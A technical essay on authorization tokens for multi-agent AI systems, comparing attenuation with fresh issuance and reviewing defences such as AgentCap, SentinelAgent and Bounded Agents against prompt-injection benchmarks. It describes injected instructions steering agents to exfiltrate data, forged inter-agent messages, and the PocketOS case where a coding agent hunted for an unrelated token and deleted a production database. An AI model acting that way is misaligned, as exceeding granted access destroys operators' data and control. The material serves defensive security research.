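Neither format limits how many tokens an agent can derive from its own, so a spending limit on each token doesn't cap the total. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a traveller who gives a coordinating agent named Atlas $5,000 for a trip to Paris. Atlas passes a limit of $1,500 to the agent that reserves flights, and each booking service checks that limits never increase along the chain. Atlas could give the flight, hotel and restaurant agents a limit of $5,000 each, and all three chains would pass that check. To enforce the total, somebody has to keep a running count of what the agents have spent.

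Asor's and Niyikiza's are two of many such proposals. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), itself an individual draft, counts several dozen on agent identity or delegation. It also reports that the IETF's OAuth group added agents acting for users to its remit in June 2026. Another proposal, Hassan's *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (2026), puts the chain in an HTTP header. Niyikiza advises against headers for the longer tokens in the June draft, because each takes up one to four kilobytes and many proxies reject headers larger than four to eight kilobytes. No working group has adopted Niyikiza's draft, which expires on 17 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

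### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines the two approaches. A policy engine decides afresh whether to allow each tool call an agent proposes, and the holder of the resulting token can pass a narrower version to another agent.

Their banking policy shows how specific the engine's decision can be. An agent may send money only for a listed purpose, such as paying a bill, and only if it already has permission to read the balance. The recipient must come from a source the policy trusts, such as the user's own request. If the recipient's name appears only in a document the agent has read, the engine denies the request. The token expires after 30 seconds and can be used only once.

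Let `a` be the action a token permits, `r` the resource, `b` the number of calls, `e` the expiry and `d` the number of further delegations allowed. A delegated token, marked with a prime, has to satisfy:

```
a' = a,   r' = r,   b' ≤ b,   e' ≤ e,   d' < d
```

The action and resource stay the same, so the researcher couldn't narrow a token for the supplier folder to a single file. Policy also has to allow the researcher's type of agent to delegate to the recipient's type, and both agents must belong to the same session.

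When an agent makes a call, a gateway traces the agent's token back to the first token in the chain. At each hop it checks the signature, the limits and whether anyone has revoked the token, without relying on earlier checks. If the company revoked the planner's token at 12:03, a call at 12:04 with a token derived from it would fail. Revocation can also be automatic. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score whenever the engine refuses a request or the host system flags a result as abnormal. Three such events in a row bring the score to 0.274, and the agent then loses all its tokens.

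Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks in which the material an agent reads contains hostile instructions. They ran 949 attacked tasks from the first and 1,054 from the second, with and without AgentCap:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Drop in completion without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
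| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

Some of the remaining attacks only tried to change what the agent wrote, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others exploited arguments that the policy didn't protect, or placed hostile text in fields that nobody had marked as untrusted.

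These large reductions provide little evidence about attenuation. Both benchmarks test a single agent that calls tools, so the reductions come from the policy engine's decision on each call. The evidence on delegation comes from software tests and from small scenarios that the researchers built themselves, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated permissions or reuse them in an unrelated session. Checking a three-level chain took a median of 0.15 milliseconds.

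The researchers also wrote the AgentDojo policies from the benchmark's own list of user tasks, an advantage that a company may not have. They did fix their policies before the runs and included no rules aimed at particular attacks. Progent, a rival system in which the language model generates the policies during the run, let through about as many attacks as AgentCap on AgentDojo with GPT-4o but completed only 59.64% of the attacked tasks. AgentCap may have done better partly because people wrote its policies knowing the tasks. Each result comes from a single run, and none of the attackers adapted to the defence.

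### Working without the issuer

If the issuer at Maya's company goes down after the planner has its first token, a chain that uses attenuation can still finish the report. The researcher derives a token for the file agent, and the file store verifies it with a public key it already has. With fresh issuance, the file agent can't get a token until the issuer is back.

The same independence means that nobody checks current policy. Suppose Maya loses access to the supplier folder at 12:01, and the researcher's token expires at 12:20. At 12:05 the researcher can still make a valid token for the file agent. If the issuer instead created each token afresh and looked up the ceiling each time, the file agent's request at 12:05 would fail.

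Short expiry times narrow this gap, and so can a list of cancelled tokens, a third-party caveat or AgentCap's revocation checks. All of these except short expiry need a recent answer from another service. Subramanian and Sengupta judge revocation extremely hard or even impossible when the resource checks tokens purely offline. In most cases, they would accept the added delay of a network call to a validation service. Even an up-to-date list records only cancelled tokens. When a rule changes, someone still has to work out which existing tokens it affects and cancel them, whereas fresh issuance applies the new rule to the next request automatically.

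Attenuation also lets each agent decide how much of its access to pass on. The researcher knows that this step needs only prices.pdf, while the issuer may have only a general rule about the supplier folder, so the researcher can make a narrower token. But it can also pass on all its permissions, since both drafts allow a child token to have the same permissions as its parent. A hurried developer may never write the code that narrows tokens, and a researcher that has been reading hostile documents may choose permissions badly. Niyikiza accepts that the resource trusts every agent in the chain to have narrowed the token sensibly.

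A company could use both methods. The issuer would limit the researcher to the supplier folder, and the researcher would narrow the file agent's token to one file. The issuer would make a policy decision at the start of the chain, but not at each hop.

### What the first token has to contain

An agent can't pass on a permission it doesn't have, so the planner has to hold the other agents' permissions as well as its own, as in GitHub's nested workflows. The planner then has the most powerful token, and it also reads whatever the other agents send back from the suppliers' documents.

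Someone also has to predict what the chain will need. If the file agent finds a scanned price list and has to save a text version, no agent above it can supply files.write unless the first token included it. The planner would have to ask the issuer for a new first token, and developers can avoid that interruption by requesting more permissions than they need at the start. Subramanian and Sengupta reduce the problem by splitting the job. At first, their travel agents can only hold seats and rooms, and Atlas gets authority to pay after the traveller has approved the whole plan.

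Niyikiza's March version addressed the problem more directly by dividing tokens into execution tokens, which could invoke tools, and delegation tokens, which could only produce further tokens. The planner could use a delegation token for file reading to give that permission to the researcher, but not to open a file. If a supplier's document led the planner's model to call the file store directly, the file store would reject the call.

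But the holder of a delegation token could also derive an execution token from it. The only extra condition was that the new token had to use a different key, which an attacker who controls the planner can easily create. The attacker could then sign an execution token for that key and read the files. The file store couldn't detect that the same attacker held both keys. To stop this, it would need a list of which keys belong to agents that may read files, and the draft doesn't provide one.

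So delegation tokens could stop a misled planner from making the wrong call, as long as its software didn't create execution tokens for itself. They gave little protection against someone in full control of the planner and its key. The June version drops the distinction between delegation and execution tokens. It recommends separate keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools, but doesn't require them, and the planner can use its first token to call any tool the token lists. Under fresh issuance, a planner can also ask for permission to read files, but the issuer will refuse unless a rule allows it, and taking over the planner doesn't let an attacker change the rules.

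## How much damage a compromised agent or stolen token can do

An attacker might copy one token from Maya's call chain or take over one of its agents. The blast radius is everything the attacker could then reach. It depends on the permissions gained, the resources that accept them, how long they last, and which other agents the attacker can call.

If the file agent receives a forwarded token with all ten of Maya's permissions, someone who copies it could open five services, whereas a fresh token would limit them to one folder.

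### Permission-minutes

A rough way to combine permissions and time is to multiply them:

```
exposure = number of permissions × minutes they remain usable
```

Thirty days is 43,200 minutes. A copied token with ten permissions and 30 days left therefore exposes 432,000 permission-minutes, while a fresh token with one permission and five minutes left exposes five. The other two combinations show where the difference comes from:

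| | 30 days left | Five minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Ten permissions | 432,000 | 50 |
| One permission | 43,200 | 5 |

Cutting the permissions reduces the exposure tenfold, and cutting the lifetime reduces it 8,640-fold. But this measure counts a minute of calendar.read the same as a minute of payments.create, even though one minute of access to the payments system could cost the company more than a month of access to Maya's calendar. The figures therefore don't show that a short lifetime is 864 times as valuable as a narrow scope.

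Damage isn't proportional to how long a token lasts or how many permissions it carries. A program can copy a small folder in seconds, so the rest of a token's five-minute lifetime adds little. A misled agent needs both files.read and mail.send to email that folder to a stranger, so adding the second permission increases the damage much more than the first did alone. Counting permissions also ignores how much each one covers.

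A company could weight each permission, but someone would have to choose the weights, and they wouldn't account for the effect of combining permissions. The measure is most useful for comparing the same permissions over different periods.

### A copied token and a controlled agent

Someone who steals only the file agent's bearer token loses access when the token expires, because getting a new one from the issuer requires the agent's key.

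An attacker who controls the file agent can use its key and keep requesting tokens. Suppose the company notices after 60 minutes and tells the issuer to refuse the agent. The attacker may have obtained a five-minute token just before that, so one permission is exposed for up to 65 minutes. In permission-minutes, the two attacks compare as follows:

| Token | Thief with a copy | Attacker who controls the agent for 60 minutes |
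|---|---|---|
| Ten permissions, 30 days | 432,000 | 432,000, or 600 if the company also revokes the token |
| Ten permissions, five minutes | 50 | 650 |
| One permission, 30 days | 43,200 | 43,200, or 60 if the company also revokes the token |
| One permission, five minutes | 5 | 65 |

The smaller figures for the 30-day tokens assume that the company revokes the token when it disables the agent, and that the revocation reaches every resource immediately. Then a 30-day token is no worse than a series of five-minute ones. Short lifetimes still save the company from having to find and cancel every token the attacker might have copied, but they mainly limit the thief. Cutting the lifetime from five minutes to one would reduce the thief's time by 80%, but the controlling attacker's time only from 65 minutes to 61. With five-minute tokens, noticing the attack after ten minutes instead of 60 would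 reduce the controlling attacker's time to 15 minutes.

Narrow permissions limit the damage whether an attacker has copied a token or taken over the whole agent. In both cases, a token with one permission exposes a tenth as much as a token with ten permissions and the same lifetime.

The 65 minutes is an upper limit, because under fresh issuance the file agent has to present a valid token from an incoming call to get a new file token. If incoming tokens also last five minutes and nobody calls the agent again, the attacker can obtain one more file token just before the last incoming token expires, so access would end within ten minutes. But a busy agent receives new calls all the time, and a compromised one can encourage them by replying that a document was incomplete and the researcher should ask again.

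Those calls may come from other people. The rule in Maya's company gives everyone in purchasing access to the same supplier folder, so a call from Tom would not give an attacker access to anything more. If the rule let the file agent read each user's own files, an attacker who controlled the agent for an hour would have access to the files of everyone who used it during that hour.

Disabling the file agent also requires the issuer to stop accepting the key the agent uses to prove its identity. If the attacker has copied that key, they can keep sending requests from another computer even after the agent's program is stopped.

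### What onward calls add

Permission-minutes leave out what an agent can get by asking other agents. Let `P(a)` be the permissions agent `a` can obtain for itself, and let `b`, `c` and so on be the agents it may call. The permissions within its reach are:

```
R(a) = P(a) ∪ R(b) ∪ R(c) ∪ ...
```

In Maya's chain, this gives:

| Compromised agent | Permission of its own | Permissions within reach |
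|---|---|---|
| File agent | files.read | files.read |
| Researcher | crm.read | crm.read, files.read |
| Planner | mail.send | mail.send, crm.read, files.read |

An attacker who controls the planner can therefore reach all three permissions, even though the issuer will give the planner only one. Under attenuation, the planner would have to hold all three itself. When the issuer decides each agent's permissions separately, the attacker has to get the CRM data and the documents through the researcher, which may refuse a strange request, and the issuer can log the token requests that follow. The formula describes the worst case, in which every agent does whatever its caller asks.

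Adding one rule about which agents may call each other can extend an agent's reach without changing any agent's permissions. For example, if an administrator lets the file agent call the researcher to check a supplier's name, the file agent's reach grows to include crm.read.

A thief who copies the file agent's token for the file store can't use it to call any agent, because its audience is the file store. The token that the researcher sends to the file agent permits no access to documents, so it scores zero permission-minutes. But a thief who can use that token could ask the file agent for the supplier documents until the token expires.

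The data an attacker reads can also give them further access. For example, if a supplier document contains a password, that password keeps working after the token that opened the document has expired.

### The Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Many companies connected it to their customer records in Salesforce, and attackers stole the OAuth tokens for those connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), by Larsen, Lin and colleagues of Google's threat intelligence teams, reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August.

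The attackers counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in a customer's database, then exported large amounts of data. In one query, they requested up to 10,000 support cases. They then searched the stolen data for more credentials, including passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues judge that the attackers stole the data mainly to collect credentials.

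Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 20 August, twelve days after the first known use of the stolen tokens, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Google later found that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It revoked those tokens.

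According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, Salesloft confirmed that the attackers had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. If they took the tokens by the end of June, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later.

Five-minute access tokens copied in June would have expired long before August, but short lifetimes alone wouldn't have stopped the attackers, because they also had refresh tokens. Under fresh issuance, there would have been no refresh token to steal, and Drift would have had to prove its identity and present a current request for each new token. If the attackers had obtained the key that proved Drift's identity, they could still have requested new tokens whenever they had a current request to present, until someone disabled Drift.

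Narrower permissions could have helped even then. If a chat needed one customer's record, the issuer could have limited the token to that record, and Salesforce would have rejected the query for 10,000 cases. A five-minute token for reading all support cases would have given much less protection, because five minutes may be enough to export many of them.

The email part of the theft offers some evidence that narrow access limits damage. The attackers could open only the Google Workspace accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same companies. The small number of mailboxes doesn't measure how much this limit helped, because the Salesforce and Google integrations differed in many other ways.

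Issuing Drift fresh tokens would not have invalidated the AWS keys and passwords in the stolen records. Narrower access would have exposed fewer of them, but the attackers could have used each one they found until its owner replaced it. A similar theft followed in June 2026. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a breach of Klue, a business intelligence platform, affected at least five security companies, again through OAuth tokens and a Salesforce integration.

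### One broad token at Vercel

In the spring of 2026, an attacker got from Context AI, a small AI company, into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, with the help of a single token. Context AI had offered office tools whose agents could act in a user's other applications. According to its *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace.

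In March an attacker broke into Context AI's systems on AWS and probably took some users' tokens, one of which appears to have opened Vercel's Google Workspace. In its account of the incident, Vercel (2026) traces what the attacker reached next:

1. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account.
2. That account led to the employee's account at Vercel.
3. From there the attacker got into one of Vercel's internal environments.
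4. The attacker then listed and decrypted settings that some customers stored at Vercel. These can include API keys, database passwords and signing keys.

The token's audience was Google and its scope did not include customers' database passwords, so counting its permissions would have missed most of the damage.

A token limited to the document the employee was editing would probably have stopped the attack at the first step. A short lifetime would have been a weaker defence, because the attacker was inside Context AI's systems and may have been able to obtain new tokens there. Once the attacker controlled the employee's account, the original token's expiry no longer mattered, because the later steps relied on other credentials.

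The keys and passwords in the stolen settings could also be used after the break-in ended. Vercel told customers to replace any that were exposed, and warned that deleting their projects or accounts would not be enough. The attacker decrypted settings that customers had not marked as "sensitive", an option that prevents anyone from reading a setting's value later.

### The PocketOS deletion

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes how an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, without anyone stealing a token. On 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine job in the company's test environment. It ran in Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. When a credential didn't work, the agent searched through unrelated files and found a token for Railway, the company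 that hosted the database. Deleting the database with that token took nine seconds.

PocketOS had meant the token for simple jobs such as managing web domains. Railway's own write-up, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token was long-lived and covered everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and could limit a project token to one environment, such as testing. Abdelwahab admits that Railway didn't make the choice clear, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required.

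Giving the agent a fresh five-minute token limited to the test environment would not have prevented this, because the agent could still have found the domain token on disk. The company would have had to apply the design to the domain token too. If that token had lasted five minutes, the copy on disk would almost certainly have expired before the agent found it. Restricting the token to domain changes would also have prevented the damage.

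Railway's narrower tokens might still have been too broad. Abdelwahab distinguishes them by where they apply, such as a project or an environment, not by what they permit there. A token for managing the production site's domains could also have allowed someone to delete the production database if both were in the same environment.

The deletion took nine seconds, so a token whose only permission was to delete databases would have used 0.15 permission-minutes. No practical token lifetime would have interrupted the deletion. An undo period would have helped more. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. It also recovered PocketOS's database, which did not depend on the token's scope or expiry.

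NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about identity for AI agents, warns that an agent with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and delete whole datasets. Even an agent with strictly limited access may look for "orphaned credentials", which nobody manages any longer, to gain more access. NIST adds that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that moving to newer authorisation systems doesn't automatically narrow access. It therefore recommends managing tokens across the whole organisation as well as limiting what each agent receives.

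### SentinelAgent

Unlike incidents, an experiment can show how the same attack would go with different tokens. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) tests a system that controls delegation between agents in government services. A central service issues every token and, as GitHub does with nested workflows, refuses to give an agent any permission that its caller lacks. The experiment therefore tests permissions that shrink along the chain, not fresh issuance with a user ceiling.

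The main test examined three checks:

- Before issuing a token, the service compares the description of the new subtask with the user's original goal.
- When the agent makes a call, a proxy compares it with the list of permitted calls in the agent's token.
- After the call, the service checks whether the agent may return that type of output.

In one of Patil's examples, an agent permitted to read benefit records tries to send data to an outside address. The proxy blocks the call because the only action the token lists is a query for records. If the agent makes that query but returns a demographic profile, the third check blocks the result because the token allows only record data, summaries and counts.

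Patil built a benchmark of 516 scenarios, of which 150 were attacks and 366 were legitimate requests. The baseline had no defence at all, so it blocked nothing:

| Checks in use | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Subtask description, with an off-the-shelf language model | 13.3% | 0% |
| Permitted calls | 86.7% | 0% |
| Type of output | 13.3% | 0% |
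| Permitted calls and type of output | 100% | 0% |
| All three | 100% | 0% |

The check on permitted calls stopped 130 of the 150 attacks. The other 20 used permitted calls to produce forbidden output, and the output check caught them. Patil also reports 88.3% for a version of the description check trained on government examples. That can't be a share of these 150 attacks, since 132 would be 88.0% and 133 would be 88.7%. The figure matches the average from a separate test on the 190 training examples.

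These results support checking each call against a short list of permitted actions. They don't isolate the effect of token design, because Patil compared the system with no defence and never varied how long the tokens lasted or how many permissions they held while keeping everything else the same. A system with broad tokens would still have blocked some of the attacks. The 86.7% also combines results that matter separately here, including 20 attacks that involved timing or reuse, such as presenting an expired token, and calls that the agent never had permission to make.

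To isolate those effects, someone would have to run the same attacks against broad and narrow tokens, each with a long and a short lifetime, and record what each attack reached. Some attackers should have only a copied token and others control an agent, because short lifetimes affect the two kinds of attacker very differently.

Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and acknowledges designing each attack category so that one of the three checks could catch it. The system also blocked all 75 attacks in two further sets, which included attempts to disguise a forbidden call with a different web address format or request method. Patil accepts that a benchmark from outside adversaries would be stronger evidence.

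SentinelAgent also limits what an agent can do after someone detects an attack. The agent has to ask the central service again before each high-risk action, such as deleting a record, so revoking its access stops the next attempt. For medium-risk actions, the agent checks at intervals. If it makes one call a second and checks once a minute, it could make up to 60 more calls after the company revokes its access. Patil describes the high-risk case as having a blast radius of zero, but that counts only actions after detection. At PocketOS, where the agent sent a single command, revocation would have helped only if someone had detected the problem before then.

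## What narrow, fresh tokens do not stop

Maya's report can still go wrong even if the issuer at her company follows its policy exactly, each agent gets one permission, each token lasts five minutes, and nobody steals a token or a key. This is because a token doesn't control why an agent acts, what it does with the data it reads, or what it tells other agents.

### Misusing a permission the agent should have

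The planner needs the mail.send permission to deliver the report. If an instruction hidden in a supplier's document reaches the planner, the planner may use its valid token to email the report to a stranger. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this unintended use by an authorized agent as a separate threat from token theft.

The company could limit the token to one recipient, but the mail service has to receive that limit. The November 2026 survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang) describes a policy that lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The issuer turns this into a general permission to send mail, so the mail service checks the token correctly and still accepts a message to anyone.

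*AIRGuard* (2026) describes a guard that sits between the agent and its tools. The agent may use information from anything it reads, but only the user's task, trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action with outside effects. The guard identifies the material that influenced each proposed action and checks whether the task and policy cover the action and its target. It can then allow the action, block it or ask for approval, among other responses. The agent could therefore take prices for the report from a supplier's document, but that document could not authorise sending the report to a new recipient.

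The guard has to track where each piece of text came from and what it may influence. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a company directory may supply Alice's address because the user has approved Alice, but an instruction in a document to copy in Bob would require a new permission. Summaries obscure this difference by mixing facts with approvals. After passing through the file agent and the researcher, a supplier's instruction may reach the planner as part of an ordinary paragraph. Restricting a source to "yes" or "no" doesn't solve this, since a single "yes" could approve the release of a confidential draft.

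### Combining harmless permissions

Reading a confidential file may be acceptable, and so may sending an email, but together they can leak the file. Surapani and colleagues argue that a check should therefore consider the earlier steps as well as the current call. Giving each token only one permission doesn't prevent the leak, because an agent can request two tokens in succession, or two agents can use one each.

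*Bounded Agents*, published by Xabier Muruaga in August 2026, describes a system that keeps track of these steps. A gateway outside the language model checks every tool call against a signed record of the session. Each agent's scope in this record has four parts: resources `R`, action types `A`, classes of data `D` and forbidden combinations `X`. At each hop, the system combines the caller's scope with the limits for the new agent's role:

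```
R_i = R_(i-1) ∩ R_role
A_i = A_(i-1) ∩ A_role
D_i = D_(i-1) ∩ D_role
X_i = X_(i-1) ∪ X_role
```

An agent can have only permissions that the agent above it has, and it inherits all of that agent's prohibitions and may be given more. As in GitHub's nested workflows, Maya's planner would therefore need every permission that the agents below it use.

The record also sets budgets for the number of hops, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, computing cost and total potential damage. Whatever the chain has already used counts against each agent's budgets. For the damage budget, every resource has a score from 0 to 1, and Muruaga suggests lowering the ceiling by 30% at each hop. If the planner's ceiling were 1, the researcher's would be 0.7 and the file agent's 0.49. A shared team document scores 0.40 in Muruaga's examples, so the file agent could read one but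 not a second. Maya's company would have to start with a higher ceiling.

The gateway records the action types used in each session. Suppose the policy forbids combining "read confidential data" with "send externally". Once the file agent has read a confidential document, the gateway refuses the planner's email to an outside address, even though the planner opened no files. An email to Maya's manager is still allowed, because sending internally is a different action type. The ban applies in either order, so an agent that has sent a harmless external email can't read a confidential document later in the same session. The policy can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a file, saving a copy and then sending the copy.

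Before allowing any call, the gateway also verifies the agent's identity, ties the call to the current task and compares it with the purpose declared at the start. High-impact actions need a single-use approval, and nothing runs if the gateway can't write to its log.

Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if every such outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the list. When an agent proposes the second action in a pair, the first is already in the history, so the gateway refuses. The proof assumes that the list is complete and does not change during the session. It also assumes that the gateway considers one action at a time; otherwise, two agents could each pass the check before the history included the other's action. A second proof shows that the resources an agent can reach never increase from one hop to the next, though they may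 stay the same.

For the tests on InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, Muruaga checked whether the gateway would refuse each attacker's tool call, without running a model. Every attack succeeds by definition when there is no defence. For AgentDojo, Muruaga ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and inserted the attacker's call after the first legitimate one, to simulate complete control of the model:

| Benchmark | Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
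|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, 1,054 cases | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, 400 cases | Stealthy | 100% | 30.0% |
| | Disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, 609 pairs of task and attack | Sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The remaining direct-harm attacks each needed only one permitted action, so there was no combination to forbid. The results also depend heavily on which pairs of actions the list forbids. When Muruaga removed one pair, successful data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, four combined reading and deleting, a pair missing from the list, and the other 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. The stealthy attacks that got through on Agent Security Bench used two data-export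 tools that the test had classified as "write".

In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system lowered the user task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points with simulated human approval. Evidence on call chains comes from 99 scenarios of two to eight hops, all of which gave the expected result. Muruaga also designed 24 attack variants against the system, which blocked 23. The remaining variant read the data in one session and sent it in the next, after the history had reset.

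Muruaga wrote both the call-chain scenarios and the lists of forbidden combinations, and all the benchmarks are synthetic. The zeros therefore show that the gateway works when someone has written the right list, but not how often companies would get the list right.

### Information that travels back up the chain

The planner has only mail.send, but by the time it writes the report it also has text from the CRM and the supplier folder. That text doesn't expire with the tokens used to fetch it. Revoking access to a source blocks future reads, as Zhou and Zhang point out, but does not remove information the agents have already stored.

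Facts can be more sensitive together than separately. Suppose the CRM shows that the company has stopped ordering from Northgate, and the folder contains a draft contract with one of Northgate's rivals. Together, these facts suggest that the company is about to drop Northgate. Maya may be allowed to read both sources, but the person who receives her report may not be.

Tallam calls this problem aggregation inference and considers it unsolved in the general case. Nobody has formally specified how a language model combines its sources, and agents may not find those sources until they are already working. Tallam cites an attack that split requests into harmless-looking subtasks and reports that it succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. Statistical databases have a similar problem, but Surapani and colleagues note that the remedies used for databases, such as adding noise to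 answers, don't transfer well to agents that combine text from many tools.

One remedy is to label data and carry the labels through every later step. The gateway could then refuse an external email if any part of it came from a confidential file. Tallam reports that a monitor that tracked which results depended on which raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%. But the labels have to be accurate and stay attached at every handover. If the report inherits the strictest label among its sources, it may become too restricted to send, and someone has to decide when to relax that label. An assistant is often useful because it works out things that no single source contains.

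### Asking a better-equipped agent

An agent that lacks a permission can ask one that has it for help. The user ceiling prevents cases like the one in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), where an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent with access for everyone's salaries.

The ceiling doesn't help if the user has the permission and only the calling agent lacks it. If the file agent is allowed to call the researcher, an attacker who controls the file agent can use it to ask the researcher for Maya's CRM records. Maya and the researcher are both allowed to read them, so the issuer grants the token. The file agent then receives data that no rule allows it to read.

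A compromised agent may not even need to make a call. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes one with few permissions that forges a message, which a more powerful agent accepts as legitimate. For example, the file agent could add to its results a false claim that Maya wants the report sent to another address. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents tend to assume that someone has approved the requests they receive from other agents.

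*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text to one another. If the file agent can return only a supplier's name, a price and a date, it has no field for a new recipient. But the price could still be false, and many tasks need more than a few fields.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) lists messages between agents as one of five routes of attack. It proposes SEAgent, a system that uses mandatory access control, meaning rules that the agents can't change. SEAgent looks for forbidden patterns in a graph of the agents' interactions. A rule could, for example, stop the planner from sending mail at the request of an agent that has read outside documents. Zhou and Zhang caution that such checks work only on interactions the monitor can observe. A broad rule could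 also block Maya's report, because its contents come from an agent that has read outside documents.

### Generous policies and badly chosen scopes

Fresh tokens repeat any mistake in the policy. If an administrator lets the file agent read every file to avoid writing a rule for each folder, every new five-minute token will let the agent read every file. Precise rules are a lot of work, partly because even Maya's ten permissions can form 1,024 different sets.

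Some researchers therefore want a language model to choose the scope by comparing the requested permissions with the meaning of the task. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, describe such a system from Cisco:

1. A trusted proxy records the user's request before passing it to the agent.
2. The agent asks for permissions through the proxy, which also gives the issuer the original request.
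3. A language model at the issuer reads the task and the description of each requested tool, and judges whether the tool suits the task.
4. The issuer creates a token for only the tools that the model approved.

El Helou and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on artificial tasks for real MCP servers. They mixed requests for tools that each task needed with requests for tools it didn't:

| Tools the task needed | Necessary requests that the model approved | Approved requests that were necessary |
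|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 93% |
| Two | 82% | 89% |
| Three | 57% | 81% |

A task that needs three tools usually fails if the issuer refuses any of them. If GPT-4o approves each tool with a probability of 57%, independently of the others, only about 19% of tasks get all three. This is close to the measured 22% (a combined false negative rate of 0.78). On a public dataset whose tasks named their steps more openly, the model approved 86% of the necessary requests in three-tool tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do much better. But the tests used unnecessary tools picked at random, whereas an attacker would pick ones that looked plausible.

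Matching by meaning also gives attackers new targets. The issuer's model reads tool descriptions, which a dishonest provider could write to mislead it. In a call chain, it may also read a task description written by an agent that has read hostile documents. El Helou and colleagues leave open how to preserve the original request through a chain of agents. A company also has to protect their proxy, since an attacker who controls it can rewrite the task.

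A company can limit this risk by using the model only to remove permissions. If `M_i` is the set that the model approves, the new token permits:

```
P_i = Q_i ∩ G_i ∩ U ∩ M_i
```

If the written rules still apply alongside the model's decision, a wrong approval can't take the token beyond those rules or the user's ceiling, although a wrong refusal can still stop the work. If the model replaces the written rules, its wrong approvals become permissions. Zhou and Zhang review CAPMAS, a system that combines model-chosen scopes with macaroons. The macaroons prevent agents further down the chain from widening a badly chosen scope, but they don't correct it.

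The calling agent's model can also set the scopes. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent that had to review a reported boundary change using satellite images, survey data and legal documents. It gave each part to a different subagent. After training, it assigned each subagent fewer tools and a smaller part of the workspace than before, and still completed the task. The example shows that a model can be trained to delegate more narrowly, but it is little evidence of how reliably a model does so.

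*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes treating the user's task itself as the authorisation. For example, if a user asks an agent to transfer a quarter of a bank balance, no fixed scope can specify the amount in advance because the agent hasn't read the balance yet. The system permits only the operations needed for the task, and no permission remains afterwards. Surapani and colleagues object that it can be unclear which operations a task includes, and that a manipulated prompt may cover more than the user intended.

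An agent's permissions can exactly match its plan even when the plan is needlessly intrusive. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent can prepare a report on its own computer or send a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. Using the service may require every permission the agent requests, but preparing the report locally avoids the disclosure. They recommend that the agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions and ask for more only if it can't find one.

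### A compromised issuer

An attacker who gets the issuer's signing key can create a token for any user, agent and scope, and every resource that trusts the key will accept it. The issuer starts from an empty set of permissions and applies a ceiling, but an attacker with the key can skip both steps. Proof of possession doesn't help, because the attacker can put their own key's fingerprint in the token. An attacker who can change the policy doesn't need the signing key, because the issuer will sign harmful tokens for them.

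*Bounded Agents* depends on this too. Muruaga assumes that attackers can't compromise the identity provider, the policy service, the gateway or the keys, so neither the proofs nor the tests cover what happens if one of them is compromised.

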